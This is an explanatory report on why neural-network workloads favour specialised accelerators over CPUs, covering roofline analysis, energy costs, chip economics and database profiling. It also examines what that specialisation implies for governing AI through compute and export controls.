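# Why AI accelerators are specialised hardware, and what that means for governing compute

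## Background: the workloads, the chips and the case for governing compute

An AI accelerator is a processor built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems. Accelerators include the large graphics processors that Nvidia sells to data centres and the chips that Google and others design for AI alone. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of these processors at once, and since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy them. In this field, "compute" means computing power, and compute governance means using computing hardware, or access to it, to oversee or steer AI. The US restrictions are one example. Whether such policies can work depends partly on how much AI hardware differs from the hardware that runs everything else.

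### Two tasks

Suppose a bank customer moves £50 from one account to another. The bank's computer finds two records, checks that the money is there, subtracts 50 from one balance and adds 50 to the other. The arithmetic is simple, but the computer must make both changes or neither, correctly handle a second payment from the same account that may arrive in the same millisecond, and keep the result if the power fails a moment later. Thousands of other customers are doing the same thing at the same time, with other records scattered across the bank's storage. This is a transactional workload, which consists of many short, independent reads and updates of records that the system must complete correctly and quickly.

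To produce the next word of a sentence, a computer running a language model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through the model's layers. At each layer, it multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, the model's parameters. This takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use, so a model that uses 70 billion parameters for each word needs about 140 billion operations to produce one word. The computer repeats this process for every word and makes hardly any decisions along the way. Small errors also do little damage. According to the textbook chapter *AI Acceleration*, a finished model can often run on coarsely rounded numbers without a major loss of accuracy.

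The unit in that count is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of work and are easy to confuse in print with FLOP per second, which measure a chip's speed.

The word "graph" is more confusing, because it has two unrelated senses in this field. A computation graph is the fixed plan of operations that makes up a neural network, such as multiplying by a table, adding a list and passing the result to the next layer. Engineers know the plan before any text arrives, so software can schedule the work in advance. A graph workload is a program that follows links between items, such as a search through a social network for friends of friends. The program can locate the next item only after reading the current one. An engineer who describes an accelerator as good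 at "executing graphs" normally means computation graphs, so the description is not evidence that the chip would search a social network well.

Training sets a neural network's parameters from data, and inference runs the finished model, as in the example of the next word. Training a large model takes a cluster, meaning many accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can work on one model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Yet a popular model runs in many copies, so inference takes the larger share of total compute. Google attributed 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021 to inference, and Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its own workload.

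### Three kinds of processor

The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor in laptops, phones and servers, including those that banks use to run transactions. It handles programs well even when the next step often depends on earlier results. For some kinds of work, engineers have long added a separate chip. In 1980 Intel introduced the 8087, a chip for floating-point arithmetic that, according to *AI Acceleration*, was up to 100 times faster at this than software on a general-purpose processor. By 1989 Intel had built the function into an ordinary CPU, the 486DX. The chapter presents this as a recurring pattern in the history of computing. The pattern is awkward for policy because a function that begins on a separate, countable chip can end up inside every processor on sale.

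The graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as a helper of this sort. Drawing a three-dimensional scene means doing the same calculations for a vast number of points, and a GPU does many of them at the same time. Neural networks also need many similar calculations done at once. Researchers began to train them on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and the present era of AI dates from then. Nvidia now sells GPUs for data centres as well as gaming cards. The two product lines have a common origin and still share much of their technology.

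Purpose-built accelerators, of which Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best known, leave out graphics hardware. The TPU's designers gave up flexibility to multiply large tables of numbers faster and with less energy. In this report, "AI accelerator" covers both these chips and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Hardware textbooks sometimes reserve "accelerator" for purpose-built chips, but a policy that covered TPUs and left out Nvidia's GPUs would miss much of the hardware on which companies train models.

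### The case for governing AI through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and 17 colleagues from universities, research institutes and industry, is the standard statement of the case for governing compute. They argue that compute matters a great deal to what AI systems can do, and that governments could feasibly control it.

For the first half of the argument, they rely on the record of the preceding thirteen years, in which the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million. Developers paid for this growth because more compute improved their models. Studies of "scaling laws" had found that a model's score on its training objective (predicting the next word, for instance) improves smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase. They also caution that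 scaling laws are less reliable guides to performance on any particular practical task, where improvement can be sudden.

The second half rests on four properties of compute.

**Detectability.** Large-scale AI needs a lot of machinery in one place. Sastry and colleagues estimate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A building that uses this much power needs permits and a grid connection, which can help analysts find it. However, owners could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also contain mainly general-purpose hardware, so analysts cannot tell from a satellite image whether anyone inside is training a model.

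**Excludability.** To use an accelerator, a developer must possess it or rent it from somebody who does, and the possessor can always cut off access. Methods and datasets are harder to withhold, because once they are public, copying them costs almost nothing. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Renting complicates control of chips, since a company can use one that never enters its own country. A US rule of November 2026 therefore extends export controls to some remote access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

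**Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and look up their speeds. One estimate is that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming a real training run achieves 30% of that maximum, the job would take about 18.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 H100s working for 78 days. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the talent of a research team. However, it is harder to establish how a chip has been used than to measure what it can do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

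A few firms control the crucial steps in making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and building a rival would take many years and billions of dollars.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent no better than "medium" on any. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the contrast behind them is sound enough because chips are physical objects, while most of the alternatives are information or people.

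The paper argues that these four properties would let a government do three things. The first is to gain *visibility* into who is developing and using advanced AI. A government might, for example, require cloud companies to check the identity of their largest customers and report very large jobs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set up roughly this kind of reporting, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The second is to influence *allocation*, meaning which projects and countries get computing power. Public clusters give more of it to university researchers, and export controls deny it to certain countries. The third is to strengthen *enforcement*. For example, the paper proposes an accelerator that communicates at full speed with only a limited number of others, so that a buyer could use it for modest jobs but could not assemble thousands into a cluster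 for a frontier model. No such chip existed when the paper was written.

The paper also explains why a regulator would govern chips, when most industries face rules on the finished product. A single copy of a model runs on little hardware, anyone who obtains the parameters can copy them, and thieves are hard to regulate, so controlling deployment alone would miss some of the most dangerous uses. Training, however, requires a large and conspicuous installation. Barnett, writing two and a half years later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, puts far more weight on this point. *The Closing Window* describes a regime in which states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move every sizeable cluster into monitored data centres and track each new accelerator from the factory. Ordinary inference would continue. If someone did train a catastrophically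 dangerous model, states would also have to monitor small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

### The limits the authors set

Sastry and colleagues do not advocate any one of these measures, and they disagree about which would be desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter summary for general readers, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise this conflict of interest themselves and say it is healthy for readers to be suspicious because of it.

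Much of the paper is about the risks of governing compute. Monitoring computation could expose private information and trade secrets, and a regulator's files on frontier training runs would be a target for spies. Licences and checks would cost money and might grow to cover much of the industry as compute use rises generally. The paper's greatest concern is that control over such a crucial resource would give governments and large firms a new form of power, which they could use to entrench themselves.

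Other limits concern whether the measures would work. Better algorithms and cheaper chips steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given level of ability. The paper argues that the most capable models of any year will still need very large clusters as long as extra compute keeps improving performance, so regulators would keep control over frontier models while losing it over less capable ones. This is a fair answer for risks that appear only at the frontier, but it does little to address capabilities that remain dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

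Some risky systems need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, and a model of similar size for designing pathogens would fall below any threshold set for chatbots. Modifying a trained model can take even less compute. With $200 and one GPU, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, whose parameters Meta had published. People who lose access to accelerators will also look for alternatives, including smuggling, foreign cloud services and larger numbers of weaker chips, and a state may try to build its own supply chain.

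The paper makes five recommendations in response to these worries. The first, on which much else depends, is to leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone. The paper also recommends that governments use technologies that protect privacy, and that they reserve controls on compute for harms so large that no penalty afterwards could make up for them. Governments should review thresholds at least once a year and subject the controls to legal safeguards, such as judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

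To support that recommendation, the paper states that no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would come near a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. It estimates that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. That is the cost of a run the size of GPT-4's, and the paper's own inputs give about $520 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher figure strengthens the paper's point.

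### Why the argument needs a separate kind of chip

A rule can exempt ordinary computing only if officials can tell AI hardware from other hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Without the difference between AI chips and other processors, the four properties would lose most of their use. A 25-megawatt data centre would still be easy to find, but it might run only booking systems. A government could still withhold processors from a buyer, but it would also be withholding them from hospitals and banks. Concentration is a partial exception, because ASML's machines also help to make phone processors and would be a bottleneck even if there were no distinct AI chips. The distinction lets a government act at that bottleneck without cutting off the supply of phone processors.

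The separation between gaming and AI chips may not last. Nothing fundamental prevents a developer from linking many gaming GPUs, with some loss of performance. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes training methods that need less communication between sites and could make large runs harder to detect. AI chips can also run other workloads, and Ansari notes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

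Mueller (2024) rejects the separation in *Rethinking AI Governance*, arguing that "AI" is a misleading label for a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. The paper's conference abstract concludes that governing this system would require awareness of nearly all computing. The two sides are partly addressing different proposals. Mueller's objection applies to any plan to govern AI applications in general through chips, since many of them run on ordinary machines. It is a much weaker objection to a rule for the few largest training runs, provided that those runs do need unusual hardware.

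### The chain of claims

That proviso is the start of a chain of four claims, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI work needs specialised chips | Theory, measurements of real programs, comparison tests | Whether slower, ordinary hardware would do for a determined developer |
| Few firms design, make and own the chips | Supply and market records | How long the concentration will last |
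| Few organisations can therefore train large models | Cost estimates and surveys | What people could do with rented or shared hardware |
| Governments can therefore govern AI through the chips | Legal texts, histories of export controls, engineering tests, trends in training methods | Whether a measure would hold against a capable state that set out to evade it |

Each of these inferences needs its own argument. Even if few organisations own accelerators, many others can use them, because cloud companies rent them to anyone who can pay. A government may also control every large cluster within its reach and still fail to govern AI, if the models it worries about come from small clusters or from abroad.

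## Theory: why neural networks and transactions favour different chips

The claim that AI work needs specialised chips starts from a choice in processor design. A processor has limited area and power, which its designer can use either to finish a single task as soon as possible or to finish as many similar tasks as possible each second, with each one taking longer. CPU designers have mostly aimed to finish single tasks quickly, while designers of AI accelerators aim for volume.

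### One task quickly, or many at once

A CPU running an ordinary program spends much of its time waiting for data, because main memory sits on separate chips and has not sped up as quickly as processors. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) reports that memory delay has improved by about 7% a year, while processor performance has improved by 22% to 52% a year. Over 40 years, the gap has grown to a factor of about 10,000.

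CPU designers therefore devote much of the chip to avoiding the wait. Caches are small, fast memories on the chip that hold copies of data the program is likely to use again. In non-numerical programs, about one instruction in ten is a branch, where the next step depends on a result that may not be ready. With branch prediction, the processor predicts that result from past behaviour, carries on, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Out-of-order execution lets later instructions run while an earlier one waits for data, as long as they do not depend on its result. The chip has to check every finished result against every instruction still waiting, and the circuits for this grow faster than the number of instructions they handle at once.

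None of this machinery does the program's own arithmetic, but it still speeds up a bank transfer, where the computer follows an index to a record, checks a balance and then takes a path that depends on the result. Adding more of it brings diminishing returns, however. González cites Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its area. A core (one complete processor within a chip) that is four times as large is therefore only about twice as fast. Four small cores in the same area could do four times the work of one small core, if the work divides into four independent parts.

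The work of a neural network divides into many thousands. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare a server CPU with a data-centre GPU of the same period:

| | Intel Xeon E5-2690v4 (CPU) | Nvidia P100 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
| Clock speed | 2.6–3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 76.8 GB/s | 732 GB/s |
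| Delay in reading the nearest cache | 5–12 clock cycles | 80 clock cycles |

The 28 is the Xeon's number of threads, or separate streams of instructions. Its cores also have vector units that apply one instruction to several numbers at once, so the gap in arithmetic is narrower than the first row suggests. Cache latency, in the last row, matters more for transactions. Converting cycles to time shows that the Xeon takes 1 to 5 nanoseconds to read its nearest cache, while the P100 takes about 73.

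A GPU can stay busy during that delay because it keeps a very large number of threads ready and switches to others when some stall on memory. Server CPUs use the same method on a small scale. IBM's Power9, for example, runs up to eight threads on a core, because server programs often leave a core idle while they wait for memory.

A bank with thousands of customers has thousands of independent tasks, but they suit a GPU poorly because they differ from one another. A GPU saves circuitry by having a group of threads (32 on Nvidia's chips) perform the same instruction at the same moment. This works for matrix multiplication, where neighbouring parts of the calculation need the same instructions. Among 32 payments, one may fail the balance check while another waits for access to a locked account. The chip then has to run each path in turn while the remaining threads stand idle.

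### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Parallel work is still not enough to keep an accelerator busy, because the numbers have to arrive from memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, turned it into the standard test of whether a program suits a chip. They preferred the term "operational intensity" and counted only the traffic between main memory and the caches, since data that the program reuses within the chip puts no load on main memory. Their model is one line:

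attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Multiplying bandwidth, in bytes per second, by intensity, in operations per byte, gives a speed in operations per second. Attainable speed plotted against intensity rises and then levels off, like the outline of a roof. The corner is the chip's balance point, which equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. A program to the left of this point is memory-bound, so adding arithmetic units to the chip doesn't make it run faster.

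AMD's Opteron X4, for example, had twice as many cores as the Opteron X2 and twice the peak arithmetic per core, but it fitted the same socket and used the same memory channels. Its peak speed was more than four times as high, so its balance point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Under the model, a program that performs one operation per byte gains nothing from the upgrade.

Williams and colleagues tested the model with four scientific routines on four computers. The computers' balance points ranged from 0.33 to 6.7 operations per byte, and the routines' intensities from 0.25 to 1.64. All 16 results stayed within the model's bounds. Most were memory-bound, even though specialists had tuned the code.

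### Three cases on one accelerator

Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second (for "dense" arithmetic, which does not rely on skipping zeros) and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a balance point of about 295 operations per byte, 44 times that of the most arithmetic-heavy machine in the 2009 test. Part of the rise comes from using smaller numbers. Per number fetched, the H100's balance point is about 590 operations, against 55 for the older machine. Chips like this are designed for programs that reuse each number hundreds of times.

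A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. The chip must read both tables and write a third, which makes 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at two bytes each. The intensity is therefore 2n³ ÷ 6n², or n/3 operations per byte. It grows with n because every number in one table takes part in n multiplications. At n = 8,192 the intensity is about 2,730, far above the balance point. The arithmetic takes at least 1.1 milliseconds and the memory traffic only 0.12, so the arithmetic units are the limit. Below about n = 885, memory traffic is the limit instead.

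The calculation assumes that the chip fetches each number only once. Tables of this size do not fit in the H100's on-chip memory, so software works through them in blocks and fetches some numbers several times. Larger blocks reduce repeat fetches, so an accelerator also needs a lot of memory close to its arithmetic units.

To generate one word for one user, the chip multiplies a table of parameters by a single list of numbers. It fetches each two-byte parameter, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and does not use it again until the next word. This is an intensity of one operation per byte, which limits the H100 to 3.35 trillion operations a second, or about 0.3% of its peak. A model with 30 billion parameters occupies 60 gigabytes. Reading it takes 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the user gets at most about 56 words a second, however many arithmetic units the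 chip has.

Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once for all of them. With 295 users, the work involving the parameters reaches the balance point. Real services fall short of that point because each user's conversation also has its own stored data, which the chip cannot share between users. Training does better because it passes thousands of words through the model at a time, which makes it a case of large-matrix multiplication.

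A program following a chain of pointers, or stored addresses, has to make its reads one after another because each read supplies the address for the next. This happens when searching a database index or a list of friends of friends. Suppose each read takes about half a microsecond. One chain then advances about two million steps a second and, at eight bytes a step, uses about 16 megabytes a second of a memory system that can deliver 200,000 times as much. The roofline greatly overestimates performance here, because the delay of each read limits the speed while bandwidth and arithmetic are both almost idle.

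Running many chains at once would make better use of the memory. Williams and colleagues cite Little's law, from queueing theory, to show that a memory system reaches its limits only when many requests are under way together. The data in transit must equal the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. With the same round figure for the delay, an H100 needs about 1.7 megabytes in transit at all times to use its full bandwidth, or some 200,000 eight-byte reads. Each chain supplies only one read at a time. A graph workload could in principle use a GPU's full bandwidth, but the programmer would have to find some 200,000 independent chains in it.

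| Task on an H100 | Operations per byte | What limits it | Share of peak arithmetic at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices | about 2,730 | Arithmetic | 100% |
| Generate one word for one user | about 1 | Memory bandwidth | about 0.3% |
| Follow one chain of pointers | Beside the point | Memory delay | Practically none |

For policy, the contrast between the upper two rows matters as much as the contrast between AI and databases. The Xeon in the earlier comparison, with a memory bandwidth of 76.8 gigabytes a second, would need about 0.8 seconds to read the 30-billion-parameter model. That is slow, but one person could still use a model running at that speed. Waiting longer would not make a large training run practical on the Xeon, because the accelerator's full advantage in arithmetic applies there. Theory therefore supports the first link in the chain of claims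 much better for training than for running a finished model on a small scale.

### The energy cost of generality

Specialised hardware can save energy as well as time, which matters because every operation uses energy and gives off heat. In *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, Horowitz (2014) concluded that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further gains would require specialised hardware.

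A general processor uses much of its energy on work other than arithmetic. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania put the energy of one processor instruction at about 100 times that of the arithmetic inside it, because the chip must also fetch the instruction, decode it and find its data. This is a teaching figure and varies between chips, but it shows how energy is saved by a matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers in one step. If one instruction starts 64 multiplications instead of one, and the overhead stays the same, the overhead per multiplication falls from about 100 times the energy of the arithmetic to about 1.6 times. This is possible when the operations are fixed in advance, because the designer then knows that all 64 multiplications will be needed. Looking up an account does not create a block of identical operations that could be grouped in this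 way.

How much energy specialisation saves depends on which chips are compared. In the best case, specialised hardware can use 10,000 times less energy per operation than software on a general-purpose chip, according to *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016), which cites work by Hameed and colleagues (2010) on the sources of inefficiency in general-purpose chips. For GPUs, which remain programmable, Thompson and Spanuth report an estimate by Nvidia, which sells them, of more than a tenfold saving in energy cost on certain applications.

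Many programs get nowhere near the best case because reading from memory takes far more energy than calculating. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading from main memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as calculating with it. Even moving the number across the chip takes about 64 times as much energy as the calculation.

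At 40 picojoules a byte, a program needs an arithmetic intensity of about 267 operations per byte before its arithmetic uses as much energy as its memory traffic. That this is close to the H100's balance point of 295 is partly luck, since the energy figures are approximate and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator, differs from ordinary memory. But a program that does many operations per byte both keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and spends a larger share of its energy on arithmetic. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) argues that most CPU applications use more energy in the memory system than in the processor, so large savings are possible only when memory is mostly idle. If a transaction system spends 60% of its energy on memory, an accelerator that did the rest of the work using no energy would save 40%.

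Lower-precision numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less memory to store. A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits and the usual 16-bit format has 11. By this rule, nearly five of the smaller multipliers fit in the space of one larger one, and each uses correspondingly less energy. Each number also takes up half as many bytes, which doubles the arithmetic intensity. Neural networks tolerate the rounding, but a bank cannot round its customers' balances to three figures, so it cannot use this saving.

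### Why specialisation waited until the 2000s

Specialised circuits have long had advantages, but for decades hardly anyone outside graphics and a few other fields found them worth paying for, because general-purpose chips were improving so fast.

They owed this to Dennard scaling, which the engineer Robert Dennard set out in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), the square of the voltage, and the frequency. Each new generation of chips cut transistor dimensions by about 30%. Capacitance and voltage both fell to 0.7 times their earlier values and frequency could rise by a factor of 1/0.7, so each transistor used 0.7 × 0.7² ÷ 0.7, or about half the power. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them 43% faster on the same power.

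Voltage then stopped falling on schedule, largely because transistors at very low voltages leak current when switched off. González puts the later decline at 15% a generation. By the same calculation, a full chip at rising frequency would now use about 45% more power each generation. By the early 1990s processors already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate, and in the mid-2000s designers ran out of ways to remove it. Clock speeds levelled off. Their rise from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz had been the largest contribution to forty years of progress, according to Hennessy (2019) in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*. Transistors went on shrinking, but a chip could no longer run all of them at full speed at once. It therefore made sense to use the surplus transistors for circuits that do one job with little energy.

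The economics changed at the same time. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a buyer who moves to a specialised chip gets a single jump in speed, and CPUs then close the gap year by year. The performance per dollar of general chips rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but less than 10% a year after 2008. The jump has to repay a fixed design cost, which they put at about $80 million for a chip on the latest manufacturing process in 2018 and $30 million on an older one. In the published version of the paper, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) calculate how many chips a buyer must need before specialising pays off. The last column below gives their results, as reproduced in slides by the Computer System Design Lab. The third column follows from the growth rates alone.

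| Speed-up from specialising | Yearly improvement in CPUs | Years until the CPU catches up | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 48% | 1.8 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 times | 8% | 9 | 81,000 |
| 100 times | 48% | 12 | 83,000 |
| 100 times | 8% | 60 | 15,000 |

Google's decision to design the TPU fits the model. In 2013 the company forecast that if each user used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity. A design cost of tens of millions of dollars was small compared with the cost of that expansion.

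The world buys millions of servers a year, which by the table is a large enough market to justify a special transaction chip even at a twofold gain. Such chips have not displaced the CPU, which suggests that a gain that large isn't available and that the CPU, with its caches and branch predictors, is already close to what transactions need. This is an inference from the model, and the cost of rewriting old software may also be part of the explanation.

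Several specialised chips have failed because of software. IBM, Sony and Toshiba's Cell processor, used in the PlayStation 3, performed best of the four machines in the roofline test. But according to Thompson and Spanuth, the line ended three years after the console appeared, partly because programmers had to manage the chip's memory by hand. GPUs were in almost every computer for years before Nvidia's CUDA programming tools made them practical for work other than graphics. Coding agents may now be lowering this barrier. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an agent write specialised programs for logic problems at an average cost of $37, and these ran about five times as fast as leading general programs. But a computer can check the answers to such problems automatically, which it can't do for most software, and a new chip still costs far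 more than a new program.

Specialised circuits need not stay on separate chips, as Intel's 8087 showed. More recently, Thompson and Spanuth found that general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone's main chip. The rest included circuits for graphics, motion and neural networks. A data-centre accelerator differs from a phone chip in how much arithmetic it can do and how much bandwidth it has, so a rule aimed at such accelerators has to set a threshold for those quantities.

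### The hardware lottery

The discussion so far has covered which chips suit neural networks. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) considers the reverse, how chips affect which research ideas succeed. In Hooker's term, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is neural networks, which lost out at first. Backpropagation, the method for training them, dates from the 1960s, and by 1989 researchers had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition. Wide acceptance took about two more decades. Hooker largely blames the hardware, because CPUs had too little memory bandwidth and did too little arithmetic in parallel for networks of many layers. Researchers then turned to GPUs, which had been built for video games. In 2012 a Google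 team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

AI hardware now favours methods built on large matrix multiplications. Capsule networks, designed to correct weaknesses in how image models handle rotation and the arrangement of parts, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Unstructured pruning, which deletes individual parameters that contribute little, shrinks a model but leaves irregular gaps in its tables of parameters. The chips described in "The Hardware Lottery" could not exploit those gaps. A new chip takes two to three years to develop and must stay useful for more than three, so designers build for methods that already have customers.

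So the need for accelerators comes from how developers now build AI, and may not apply to AI in general. A rival method that ran well on CPUs would remove that need, which is the first link in the chain. Hooker admits that nobody can test which ideas would have won on other machines, and the capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. But the same forces also preserve the need for accelerators. As long as money and research follow matrix multiplication, a rival has to beat methods tuned for years on hardware made for them, so a sudden move away from accelerators is unlikely, though possible.

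### From ceilings to real programs

A roofline is an upper limit on performance, and a program can run far below it. A method's intensity can also vary with the code and the hardware. In the 2009 tests, rewriting the code for multiplying a mostly empty matrix raised its intensity from 0.17 to 0.25 operations per byte. The intensity of one version of a signal-processing routine rose from 1.09 to 1.64 on machines whose caches could hold a whole slice of the data. One stage of that routine only rearranges numbers and does no floating-point arithmetic.

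Most programs mix irregular work with regular, parallel work. A database follows pointers to find one account, but it may also scan millions of records to total the day's sales, a task that is regular and parallel. A language-model service multiplies matrices, but it also schedules requests, splits text into pieces and looks up stored conversations. How much an accelerator helps depends on the proportions. If 90% of a program's running time becomes 100 times faster and the remaining 10% stays the same, the whole program speeds up only about ninefold. Somebody has to run the program and measure where the time goes to find the 90% figure, because it can't be derived from theory.

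## Measurements of real programs: databases, graphs and language models

Processors contain counters that record events such as completed instructions and cache misses while a program runs. Engineers use these counters to profile a program, or work out where its time goes. Many profiles include stalls, which are periods when a core completes no instructions because it is waiting for data, more instructions or an earlier result.

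### Transactions

*DBMSs On A Modern Processor* (Ailamaki, DeWitt and colleagues, 1999) profiled four commercial databases on a computer with one 400 MHz Intel Pentium II Xeon. All the data was in main memory, so waits for the disk did not affect the results. On simple queries over a table of 1.2 million records, the processor spent about half its time stalled.

The order in which a query read records greatly affected how much of its time a database spent waiting for memory. One database spent 20% of its time waiting when it scanned the whole table, but 50% when it used an index, even though the index let it read fewer records. A scan reads records that lie next to each other, so each fetch from memory also brings in data the program will need next. The records an index points to are scattered, so a fetch is less likely to bring in the next one.

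The team also ran TPC-C, the industry's standard transaction test, which simulates a wholesaler handling orders and payments. The processor spent 60% to 80% of the time waiting for memory. An average instruction took 2.5 to 4.5 clock cycles, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for analytical queries. More bandwidth would probably not have helped much, because even the simple queries rarely used more than a third of what was available, so the limit was the delay of each read, as it is when a program follows a chain of pointers.

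Some of the waiting was for the database's own code. The Xeon's nearest cache held only 16 kilobytes of instructions, and fetching instructions that did not fit took an average of 20% of the running time on the simple queries. A core can often do other work while it waits for data, but it stalls when it runs out of instructions. Matrix multiplication rarely has this problem because it repeats a short loop.

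These figures are approximate. Ailamaki and colleagues estimated the time lost to some stalls, including reads from main memory, by counting events and multiplying by a typical delay, which overstates the loss when waits overlap. Their TPC-C test was also small, with ten users and one warehouse.

Even when a processor is not stalled, it may be doing work other than the transaction itself. *OLTP Through the Looking Glass 16 Years Later* (Zhou, Leis and colleagues, 2025) revisits a 2008 experiment by Harizopoulos, Abadi, Madden and Stonebraker. The earlier team ran TPC-C, a benchmark for online transaction processing (OLTP), on a conventional disk-based database called Shore. They found that the overwhelming majority of processor time went on supporting services. These services managed copies of records in memory, locked records so that two customers could not change the same balance at once,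 and kept a log for recovering after a crash.

Newer databases have removed much of this work. VoltDB, the main subject of the 2025 tests, keeps its data in memory and divides it among the processor's cores. Each core handles one transaction at a time on its own share, so it needs no locks. Zhou and colleagues ran VoltDB on a Google Cloud server with 16 virtual processors from Intel's 2013 Haswell generation and sent it requests from a second machine. The table shows the share of the server's processor time used for communication.

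| Test | Application runs the transaction's logic | Database runs the transaction's logic |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up single records (YCSB-C) | 68% | 68% |
| Recording votes in a phone poll (Voter) | 63% | 51% |
| Orders and payments (TPC-C) | 47% | 23% |

An application that runs the logic itself sends the database a series of queries and waits for each answer, whereas a single request starts the whole transaction if the database runs the logic. A lookup needs one query either way, so its figure does not change.

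A customer waited 410 microseconds for a lookup, but only 34 of those were spent on the lookup itself. A chip that did this part instantly would shorten the wait by 8%. It could have a larger effect on the number of transactions a server handles, raising it by up to 1.5 times for lookups and 4.3 times for TPC-C with the logic in the database. But the chip would have to be good at finding, comparing and updating records, which a matrix unit doesn't do.

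Zhou and colleagues tried software remedies. Bypassing the operating system's network code raised the share of processor time spent on the lookups themselves from 33% to 54%. In *Tux*, Zhou, Leis and colleagues (2025) went on to develop networking software that fits into existing databases. VoltDB was an easy case because every transaction stayed within one core's share of the data. Transactions that span several machines need extra messages, and the team expects communication overhead to be even higher for them.

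### Mixed work in data centres

Kanev, Darago and colleagues measured more than 20,000 Google machines over three years for *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer* (2015). The machines ran thousands of applications, which were so diverse that the team called for processors that could handle that variety without losing performance. Cores stalled often and computed heavily in bursts. Typical programs benefited more from short memory delays than from high memory bandwidth.

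Nearly 30% of processor cycles went on what Kanev and colleagues call the "datacenter tax", the low-level tasks that many programs share, such as compressing data and packing it into messages for other machines. They thought these tasks were prime candidates for specialised circuits in future server chips. Even if such circuits removed the tax completely, the same processors could do only about 1.4 times as much work. An AI accelerator would not provide these circuits. The measurements predate large language models, so they describe web services and the systems behind them, and a data centre built for AI would look different.

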